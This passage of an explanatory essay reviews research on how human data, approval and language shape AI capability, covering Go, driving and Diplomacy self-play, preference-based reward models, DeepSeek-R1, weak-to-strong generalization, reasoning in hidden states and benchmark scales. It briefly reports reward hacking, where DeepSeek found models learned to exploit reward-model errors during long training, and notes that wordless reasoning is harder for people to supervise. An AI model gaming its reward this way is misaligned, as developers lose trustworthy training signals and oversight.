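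The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, rated 5,185, then beat AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, by 89 games to 11. This might mean that AlphaGo Master kept habits learned from people even after a great deal of self-play. But its developers had also given it some hand-written knowledge about Go, and Silver and colleagues don't report a version that differed only in the human games. The result doesn't show how much of the gap came from those games, or whether further training would have closed it.

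The evidence therefore supports a ceiling only for systems that learn purely by imitation, and even that ceiling depends on how the model chooses its answers. A low temperature let the chess models outperform every player they had learned from, unless the players' mistakes were too similar. AlphaGo Master and AlphaProof are strong evidence against the broader claim that any system that starts with human data must stay near human level. But both had a reliable way to check their results, and many tasks that people care about have no equivalent of a Go score or a proof checker.

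Training that starts from human examples could still reach a lower final level than training that starts from nothing, as may have happened in Go. This is much harder to test for language models, because the test would require a system that acquired a similar range of abilities without human text. No such system exists yet, so human data is the only starting point known to produce that range. In games that involve cooperating with people, staying close to human play can itself be an advantage.

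## Where resembling people improves performance

AlphaGo Zero did well without human habits because a Go program only has to beat its opponent. The success of a program that works alongside people also depends on what they expect of it. Such a program can work very well with copies of itself and still fail with people because they do things differently. In these tasks, using human behavior as a reference can make a system more capable.

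### Why practising alone can fail

In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound self-play methods for such games lead to a strategy that doesn't lose on average against anyone, provided the game is balanced. This holds whether or not the opponent plays like a person.

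This guarantee does not hold in cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two tiny games. In the competitive one, the program picks a move that earns it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, both players receive the same score, so the program picks the move that leads to 8 points if its partner continues correctly. The partner blunders instead, and both get 1 point, the worst possible result.

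Partners can also fail when neither makes a mistake. Two cars that meet on a narrow road will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash if they choose differently. A program that practises with copies of itself may settle on keeping left, and will then crash in France, where drivers keep right. More of the same practice won't correct this, because the program already never crashes with its copies. It has to learn from people which side they use, because the rules of the game don't specify one.

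Bakhtin and colleagues see language as the clearest case where resembling people improves performance. Programs that invented their own way of communicating with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English, even with infinite computing power.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human driving data it takes to fix this problem on simulated roads. The simulator used nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. A simulated car earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. The reward didn't depend on lanes, speed or giving way, so a car could in principle earn it by driving backwards or on the wrong side of the road.

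They trained their driver in two stages:

1. One network learned to copy what the human driver of the recording car did at each tenth of a second. It drove badly. With 30 minutes of data, it completed only 37% of test trips without a collision or leaving the road.
2. A second network started from random behaviour and drove among copies of itself for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. It learned from the reward, but also paid a penalty for departing from the first network's choices.

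Training adjusted the second network to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{PPO}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[ D_{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and minimising it makes rewarded actions more likely. In the second term, *o* is what the car observes, τ gives the copy's probability for each action, and π gives the new driver's. The KL divergence between them is zero if they agree, and grows as the new driver becomes less likely to do things the copy would do. For example, the copy might brake at a junction 80% of the time and drive on 20%. If the new driver brakes half the time, the divergence is about 0.19, and if it brakes 1% of the time, about 3.2. The copy drove badly, so the new driver had to depart from it. The weight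 λ was only 0.075, which let the new driver do so where this earned enough reward.

In the main test, the network drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
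|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART (imitation) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes to 3 hours of human driving data, the car caused about a third as many collisions as it did without any, and fewer than half as many as SMART, an imitation system trained on 52 days of recordings. The collisions were also milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the point at which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0% with human data.

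With 30 minutes of human data, the car completed 96.8% of trips without a collision or leaving the road, compared with 96.7% with no human data. This overall success rate barely rose because the car left the road more than twice as often. Ten minutes of data increased total collisions and lowered the success rate to 94.1%. A model of human driving fitted to so little data is probably a poor guide to what people do.

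It is also unclear how much of the gain came from sharing human conventions. Cars trained by self-play alone tended to rush, because their training gave less weight to later rewards. They finished in 3.8 seconds on average, while the cars with the penalty took 6.4. Thirty minutes of human data also cut collisions among copies of the same driver from 1.0% to 0.2%, although the copies already shared whatever conventions they had. So some of the benefit probably came from driving more slowly. A comparison with cars that were simply penalized for speed would help separate the two explanations.

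Another weakness of the test is that the replayed drivers don't react. They won't brake for a car that pulls out, and may hit it from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues also ran the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths using simple rule-based cars that keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The at-fault rate was then 3.8% without human data and between 2.2% and 3.6% with it, depending on the amount. In replays of the same 200 scenes, the improvement was larger, from 4.9% to between 2.1% and 3.0%. But SMART did about as well in those replays, at 2.7%. No person drove alongside any of these systems, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far the results would apply to real roads.

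Even the cars trained by self-play alone used some human data, because their road layouts, starting positions and destinations came from recorded traffic. For cars also trained on 30 minutes of human driving, practising on 50,000 different scenes instead of 10 cut the at-fault rate from 14% to 0.7%.

Even so, the study is good evidence that a small amount of human data can improve a system that mostly teaches itself. It doesn't show that more resemblance to people is always better. SMART scored highest for realism, at 0.755 against 0.725 for the self-play driver with 30 minutes of human data, but it caused more collisions in the main test.

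### Diplomacy against real people

Researchers have tested the same idea with human players in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. In the version without negotiation, players communicate only through their moves. They all give their orders at once. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Allies often have several equally good plans, which can differ, for example, in who attacks and who supports, and they fail if they pick different ones.

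Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. It beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. This version has the same rules for moving and supporting units as the standard game, but no allies.

In the full game, seven equal players would average 14.3% each. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. When the researchers trained DORA twice from different random starts, each version also scored below 14.3% among six copies of the other, at 7.5% and 3.2%. The two versions had apparently learned different ways of cooperating.

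For the 2022 paper, the researchers trained a program called Diplodocus by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play, much as in the driving study. Two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and a program called BRBot played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program, but not which one. The table also gives scores from separate games among programs.

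| Program | Use of human games | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for departing from human play throughout training | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker minimum penalty | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Practised with partners that copied people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Started from human play, then trained freely | 15% | not tested |
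| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

In the tournament with people, DORA ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, while the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. The scores have a standard error of three or four percentage points, which is small enough to leave a clear gap between Diplodocus and DORA. But Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot.

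DNVI began with human play but drifted away from it during self-play, and it scored barely more than DORA. So a human starting point wasn't enough in Diplomacy, and the program also needed something to keep it compatible with people while it improved.

### Acting like people or knowing how they act

BRBot and Diplodocus complicate the claim that resemblance itself helps, because both needed a model of how people play more than they needed to play that way. BRBot was not penalised for departing from human play. It practised with partners that copied people and learned whatever worked with them. Diplodocus planned on the assumption that other players would stay near human play to varying degrees, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with only a very weak pull towards human ones.

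Carroll and colleagues tested this more directly with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens and trained a network to copy the players. They then used reinforcement learning to train a cook to earn as many points as possible with that network as its partner. Other cooks practised only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar programs.

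The researchers paired 60 people with these cooks. The cook trained with the human copy scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in two. In some cases, it and a human partner did significantly better than two people together. In simulation it also did better than the copy itself, so learning to work with people was more useful than imitating them.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, cooks trained by self-play usually relied on everyone going round in one particular direction, and they kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited by it while their human partner filled the other.

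Carroll and colleagues considered a different explanation, that the human copy behaved erratically and so prepared its partner for a wider range of situations. If so, any sufficiently varied partner would work. They thought this unlikely, partly because practising with a population of programs hadn't solved the problem, but they didn't rule it out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives this idea some support. In tests with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi, an agent built around a diverse set of conventions, was the only one of four to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human, though the margin was only just statistically significant.

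Varied training partners must also reflect what people want, which a system can miss if it practises only with partners that pursue the official score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a varied pool of partners that all made onion soup. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent added onions and produced worthless mixtures. The paper recommends including partners with human preferences, even if those preferences earn fewer points.

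### Seeing things as people do

A system can also resemble people in its internal representations, the patterns of numbers that a network computes from its input. For example, a vision model matches most people's judgments of similarity if its numbers for a dog are closer to those for a wolf than to those for a car. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked whether this kind of match makes a model better, including at few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a handful of examples.

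They began with a theory in which a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a dog than a car?" The student hears the answers but has its own sense of what is alike, and disagrees with the teacher on a proportion ε of questions. The information that each answer carries, in bits, is then

$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

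With no disagreement, each answer gives the student one bit of information. At 10% disagreement it gives about 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers, and at 50% it gives none. At 90% it gives about 0.53 bits again, because a student that knows it nearly always disagrees can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts that learning will be easiest when similarity to people is either high or low, and hardest in between.

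Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human judgements of how similar pairs of images are. The most human-like models were best at learning new categories from 1 to 80 examples each, and the least human-like generally did better than those in the middle. The pattern was similar for photographs that fool most models. By one measure of similarity, the five most human-like models identified 60% of these photographs correctly, compared with 10% for the five nearest the average and 31% for the five least human-like.

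These results fit the theory less closely than they seem to. A student benefits from reversing the answers only if it disagrees with the teacher more than half the time, but the researchers measured how human-like each model was relative to the average model. A model can be much less human-like than average without disagreeing with people most of the time. The models also differed in design, size and training, which may explain why the least human-like did well. Similarity to people accounted for about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example, which is substantial but leaves most of it unexplained. It was a weaker predictor of learning to recognise handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the everyday objects that people had judged.

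Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient, but not necessary, for good performance. They add that human representations may not help at all with problems such as protein folding, where a model should match the laws of physics instead.

Changing one model and testing it before and after gives better evidence of cause than comparing hundreds of different models. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), where they further trained existing vision models to match human judgements. They compared the models' few-shot learning on eight tasks before and after this training, and also tested the models on unfamiliar kinds of data. They report that moving a model's representations closer to human concepts can improve few-shot learning more than methods designed for that purpose.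 This supports the view that resembling people causes better performance on tasks in which people choose the categories.

But vision models can also become very accurate without becoming more human-like. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, studied how closely networks match the vision of primates, including people. They found that the match used to improve as networks became more accurate, but on three benchmarks it has levelled off, and in some cases become worse, as accuracy has reached or passed the human level. They suggest that the newer networks may use visual strategies that primates don't. This is consistent with the evidence on few-shot learning, because a network trained on an enormous number of labelled images has less need of human assumptions to make up for missing data.

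### When the human answer is the right one

Across these results, resembling people, or at least knowing how they behave, helps when a task has several solutions that look equally good to the system and people determine which one works. Other drivers determine which side of the road is safe, and Diplomacy players determine which plan will get support. People also decide what counts as a chair, so a model that groups objects as they do can learn the category from fewer examples. But human opinion has no effect on how a protein folds or who wins a game of Go. Human examples may still speed up learning there, but a system loses nothing by finding a solution that no person would have chosen.

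In these cases, the reason to use human data is that the task calls for it, not that intelligence is defined in human terms. Legg and Hutter's measure is defined without reference to people, but an agent in an environment with human drivers would still score higher on it by learning human conventions.

The advantage of resembling people also depends on who the other participants are. SearchBot, which had learned from human games, scored almost nothing against six copies of DORA because its habits were the unfamiliar ones in that group. Likewise, if one program drove nearly all the cars on a road, a car that drove like a person might cause more trouble than it avoided, though its driving style could still help around pedestrians.

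## Human approval and human language as constraints

The people who judge a model's answers often don't determine which answer is right, whereas drivers do determine which side of the road is safe. A medical answer can be right even if every judge prefers a different one, but a model that developers reward for approval will learn to give the answer the judges prefer.

### How approval becomes a number

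Most questions have no score like the one at the end of a Go game, so developers ask people which of two answers to a question they prefer. They use many of these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to rate any answer with a number. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly, without asking a person about each one.

The usual formula resembles those behind chess ratings. It assumes that the probability *q* that judges prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

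$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose A is the better answer. If judges prefer it 90% of the time, its reward is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. If they can barely tell the difference and prefer it 55% of the time, its reward is higher by only 0.2. If it looks worse to them and they prefer it 40% of the time, its reward is lower by 0.4, and training penalises the model for giving the better answer.

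A gap of 0.2 could mean that the answers are almost equally good, or that A is far better in a way that judges rarely notice. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, so superficial qualities can outweigh real improvements. If judges prefer a confident tone 80% of the time, the gap for tone is 1.4, about seven times the gap for an improvement that they recognise 55% of the time.

A small gap can still be enough if nothing else separates the answers. Developers usually penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour, much as in the driving study. With a penalty of weight β, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the model's original odds of giving A and not B by (*q*/(1−*q*)) to the power of 1/β:

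| Judges who prefer the better answer | Reward gap | Change in odds, β = 1 | Change in odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | × 9 | × 3.5 billion |
| 55% | 0.2 | × 1.2 | × 7.4 |
| 40% | −0.4 | × 0.67 | × 0.017 |

With a weak penalty, even a 55% preference makes the better answer much more likely. The 40% case gets worse, because the model moves further towards the judges' mistake. The chess models that always took the most common move also repeated mistakes that many players shared. In this idealised calculation, approval slows progress where judges are right slightly more often than wrong, and blocks it where they are usually wrong.

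### Rewards checked by results

Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. For example, a person who rates a soup recipe without tasting the soup can only guess how good it is. Silver and Sutton would rather base rewards on measured results and have people set the broad goals.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in subjects where a program can check the answer. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one program compared the model's final answers in mathematics with the known ones, and another ran its code on prepared tests. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because it had found that during long training a model learns to exploit the reward model's errors (reward hacking). It also suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people would limit what the model tried.

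The resulting model was much weaker at writing and at answering open-ended questions, where no program can check the result. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek therefore went back to reward models for such requests. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, judged helpfulness by comparing each pair of answers four times in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs, all with a clear difference in score. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

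An AI judge is cheaper than a human one, but DeepSeek-V3 had learned from human text, so its judgments may still have reflected human standards indirectly. Checking results also has limits, because code can pass every prepared test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to try.

### When the teacher knows less than the student

The most serious problem for human approval arises when a system knows more than all of its judges. Burns and colleagues (2023) studied an analogous case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had a small language model, standing in for human supervisors, label examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model generally became more accurate than the small one, though usually less accurate than if it had learned from correct labels.

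A student can surpass its teacher in this way because it already knows a lot, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. If the teacher is sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, the student has no pattern to learn from the teacher's random mistakes, but it can learn a consistent mistake, such as always taking sarcasm literally.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) makes the limits more exact by deriving upper and lower bounds on the student's errors. It traces the main limits to the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to do well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Training also has to stop early enough, because a student that fits the labels too closely copies the teacher's errors.

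For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student's error is smaller than its teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 10 and the student's answers differ from the teacher's by 3, the student's error is at most 7. Without those assumptions, the student could disagree with the teacher because the student is wrong.

These findings count against the simple claim that a system can't exceed the people who supervise it. They are less reassuring about human judges, whose mistakes are often systematic. Like the teacher who takes sarcasm literally, a judge who regularly mistakes confidence for knowledge makes an error that a capable student could learn very well.

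### The statistical case against copying people

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue against fitting AI systems to observed human behaviour before release unless it is strictly necessary. Their target includes training on human approval. They draw on a long list of errors that survey statisticians know well:

- The judges may differ from the people who will use the system, and people who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree.
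- Judges tend to agree with what they are asked, or to favour the first or last option.
- Ratings may fail to capture the quality that the developers had in mind.
- Earlier AI answers may already have changed what judges consider a good answer.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove these errors. If 70% of judges like long answers but only 40% of users do, asking ten times as many judges gives a more precise estimate of what judges like, not what users like.

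Rodemann and colleagues argue that such training not only misrepresents what people want but also restricts a system to what people can perceive or find useful, which limits what it can discover. Part of their evidence is that AlphaGo Zero outplayed the version of AlphaGo that had learned from human games, but a better network accounts for some of that lead.

Most of the errors on their list don't support the larger claim. A sample of judges is biased only relative to the people whose wishes the developers should have measured. Such bias is a reason to measure those wishes better, which assumes that the system ought to serve them. The list shows how a system could become less useful to people, but not that it would get worse at predicting how a protein folds.

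As an alternative, Rodemann and colleagues recommend stating principles in advance. They say people are good at choosing rational principles but bad at following them. One such principle is that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice. Most people accept this, yet in experiments many choose juice over tea. A program can prevent the inconsistency by inferring the third preference from the first two instead of asking about it.

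But if someone's choices really are circular, the order of the questions determines the result. If the program asks about tea and coffee and then about coffee and juice, tea ranks first. If it asks about coffee and juice and then about juice and tea, it infers that the person prefers coffee to tea, and coffee ranks first. The principle makes the answers consistent without showing what the person wants.

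Rodemann and colleagues also report an experiment comparing two methods of choosing the next word in text written by GPT2-XL, an older language model. The first method produced text that more closely resembled human writing, scoring 87% against 83% on a measure of resemblance. The second scored higher on a measure of coherence and variety, 90% against 82%. People who compared the texts judged the second method's text more coherent 66% of the time.

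Rodemann and colleagues take this experiment to show the advantage of a stated principle over observed behaviour. It is good evidence that resembling human writing and pleasing human readers are different goals. But readers' preferences decided which method was better, and those preferences are also observed human behaviour. The result therefore supports using human approval as the standard instead of resemblance to human writing, and both are human standards.

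They accept that dismissing observed behaviour entirely might create systems that "fail to serve human needs", and they call for a middle ground. How much weight observed behaviour should get probably depends on the question. A writing assistant has to learn from its user whether they like short sentences, because no general principle settles that. Whether a bridge will stand is an engineering question, and a load test is better evidence than people's approval.

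### One language at a time

Human standards can also affect the reasoning that current language models often write out before answering hard questions. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in this reasoning, which did not lower its reward because the reward depended on the final answer and the layout.

DeepSeek wanted R1's reasoning to be readable, so it added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. It also trained a smaller model with and without this reward. With it, the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the overall loss as slight and justifies it on the grounds that people prefer readable reasoning. Readable reasoning also makes it easier for people to supervise a system.

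This is unusually direct evidence that a human preference can lower performance, because DeepSeek compared versions of one model that differed only in the reward. But both versions reasoned in human languages, so the comparison shows how much keeping to one language lowers performance and gives little evidence about whether reasoning in words at all lowers it. Silver and Sutton suspect that it does, because they think human language is highly unlikely to be the best possible medium for computation.

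### Reasoning without words

A language model doesn't need words internally. At each step it computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and converts this into a probability for every possible next word. Normally it then picks one word and uses it as its next input. If it gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, then picks "left", its next input contains only "left".

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, had a language model take its hidden state as the next input instead of first converting it into a word. They call each such state a continuous thought and the method Coconut. They point out that most words in written reasoning only make the text fluent, while a few require a lot of planning, yet a model spends nearly the same amount of computing on each. They also cite brain scans in which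 the regions that handle language stay largely inactive while people reason, which would mean that requiring a machine to reason in words doesn't make it think as people do.

The researchers first trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on solutions with every step written out. They then replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on, until the model reasoned entirely without words. The continuous thoughts only had to help the model predict the remaining text, not reproduce the text they replaced.

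The researchers tested the resulting model on school mathematics problems and two sets of logic puzzles. In the harder set, the model had to find a path with many dead ends through statements about invented categories, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | School mathematics | Easier logic puzzles | Harder logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
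| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Continuous thoughts, trained in stages | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Blank "pause" symbols, trained in stages | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Continuous thoughts, no stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

On the harder puzzles, continuous thoughts beat written reasoning by almost 20 points and produced about 14 words or symbols per answer, compared with 49 for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to keep several options open. In one puzzle, the model first gave its highest probability, 33%, to a branch it later dropped. After the next thought, it gave 87% to a step on another branch. On the same puzzle, the model trained on written reasoning reached a dead end and made up a link to continue.

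The results with blank symbols cast doubt on how much continuous thoughts contributed. Blank symbols carry nothing forward from the previous hidden state, yet models using them did nearly as well on both sets of puzzles. A model trained in the same stages with no intermediate thoughts still got 95.5% on the harder set, so most of the gain there seems to have come from gradually removing the written steps during training. In mathematics, continuous thoughts beat blank symbols by 10 points, but written reasoning beat both.

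The most telling failure, in the last row of the table, came when the model was trained without written solutions. It did no better with continuous thoughts than when it answered directly, and it did much worse on the easier puzzles. The model needed examples written in human language to learn to reason without words.

Later methods keep some of this scaffold. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, a 2025 method that trains a model to reason in hidden states. At certain steps, it also trains the model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses two other 2025 methods, SoftCoT and Soft Thinking, as points of comparison. SoftCoT has a small assistant model produce the hidden thoughts and translates them for a larger model. Soft Thinking feeds back a blend of words weighted by their probabilities, so in the earlier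 example the next input would be 60% "left" and 40% "right".

The experiments in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* used GPT-2 and models with about one and four billion parameters, all small by current standards. Hao and colleagues call for research on building latent reasoning into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Their results give reason to suspect that words restrict some kinds of search, but are weak evidence that words hold back the strongest systems.

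### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go, through self-play, without human approval or human language. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and patterns inside AlphaZero's network, even though it had not been trained on any human games.

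Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what was left over, meaning ideas that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They searched in three steps:

1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered, and looked for a pattern in its hidden numbers that was stronger along the preferred line. They treated each such pattern as a concept.
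2. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't learned it could do so from example positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described a concept better than patterns from human games did, and dropped another 27.1% of those remaining because they failed this test.

The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles before trying new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

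| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, the reported spread of results implies a standard error of at least 0.3, but the gain is still more than twice that.

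The study has other weaknesses, which it largely acknowledges by calling itself a proof of concept. Some puzzles may have been harder than others. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions to rule this out. Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, so an equally strong move would have counted as a failure.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it provoked a pawn to attack it, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour weakened the black king by drawing the pawn forward, so White could give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for two lesser ones a few moves later. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. Commenting on another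 puzzle for the same concept, one grandmaster called an idea of AlphaZero's useful but "not natural".

If the gains reflect real learning, people seem able to learn at least some ideas beyond current human knowledge. The study can't show how many such ideas people couldn't learn, because the researchers selected only ones that another system could learn from a few examples. Even after studying these ideas, the champions missed more than half of the new puzzles.

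The grandmasters also learned from examples alone. Schut and colleagues gave no verbal explanation because, they note, any description in words will make a new concept sound like an old one. People can evidently learn some things from a machine that nobody has yet found a way to put into words.

Human approval would probably have been a poor guide to these moves at first. The champions, who are among the best living judges of chess, initially chose a different move from AlphaZero's in 39 of 52 puzzles. Rewarding AlphaZero for agreeing with them would have discouraged its choice in those 39. The champions later improved, which suggests that judges can learn to recognize what they had missed, provided that the system has learned from something other than their approval and has an idea to teach them.

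## Measuring systems that exceed human performance

Grandmasters didn't have to judge AlphaZero's play to establish that it was better than theirs, because chess games have winners and chess ratings have no maximum. Most tests of AI, however, have a maximum score set by people.

A human baseline is the score that a particular group of people get on a test under particular conditions. Suppose ordinary adults average 30 on a 50-question test and specialists average 45. A system that scores 40 is above human level if the baseline is ordinary adults, but below it if the baseline is specialists. A system that scores 50 is above both baselines, but the test can't show how far its ability exceeds either group's, because there are no questions left. If the answer key has two errors, a system that answers every question correctly will score only 48, while one that makes the same two errors and gets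 the rest right will score 50.

A test stays useful after systems pass its human baseline, as long as harder questions remain. It is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. How soon that happens depends on how hard a question people can write and check.

### A scale without a human ceiling

Psychologists separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions with a method called item response theory. In a common version, the chance that a test-taker gets an item right is

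$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With *a* = 1.5, two systems of different ability would do as follows:

| | Items of difficulty 1 | Items of difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|
| System of ability 3 | 95% | 18% |
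| System of ability 5 | 99.8% | 82% |

The stronger system would get about five more items right out of 100 easy ones, a difference that luck could easily hide, and about 64 more right out of 100 hard ones.

The formula doesn't refer to people. Researchers can give people the same items and place them on the scale, but only as one more group of test-takers. The scale still needs suitable items. If a system answers every item correctly, the formula fits its results better the higher we assume its ability to be, without limit, so the results give only a rough lower bound on that ability.

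*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this method to whole benchmarks. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, wrote the paper, and the method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. If several systems have been tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch can then compare a system tested only on the first with one tested only on the second.

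The numbers on such a scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving *a*. Epoch therefore has to fix two points, and according to *Frontier Lag* (2026) it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 doesn't mean anything in human terms. The benchmarks behind the index cover coding, mathematics, work as an agent, knowledge and writing, so people still decide what it measures, even though human scores don't limit the scale.

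Because the index has no maximum, researchers can also use it to look for changes in the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

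A single ability score also assumes that roughly the same items are hard for all systems. If one system is strong in mathematics and weak in law, and the opposite is true of another, their order on the index depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the human move count

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, includes human performance in its scoring formula. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, most of them private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. Like Chollet's original ARC test, the games assume only core knowledge.

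Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline *h* for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If a system needs *a* actions, its score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The printed formula allows a level score of 132%, but the surrounding text gives a maximum of 115%. Later levels count for more, so the weights in a five-level game are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

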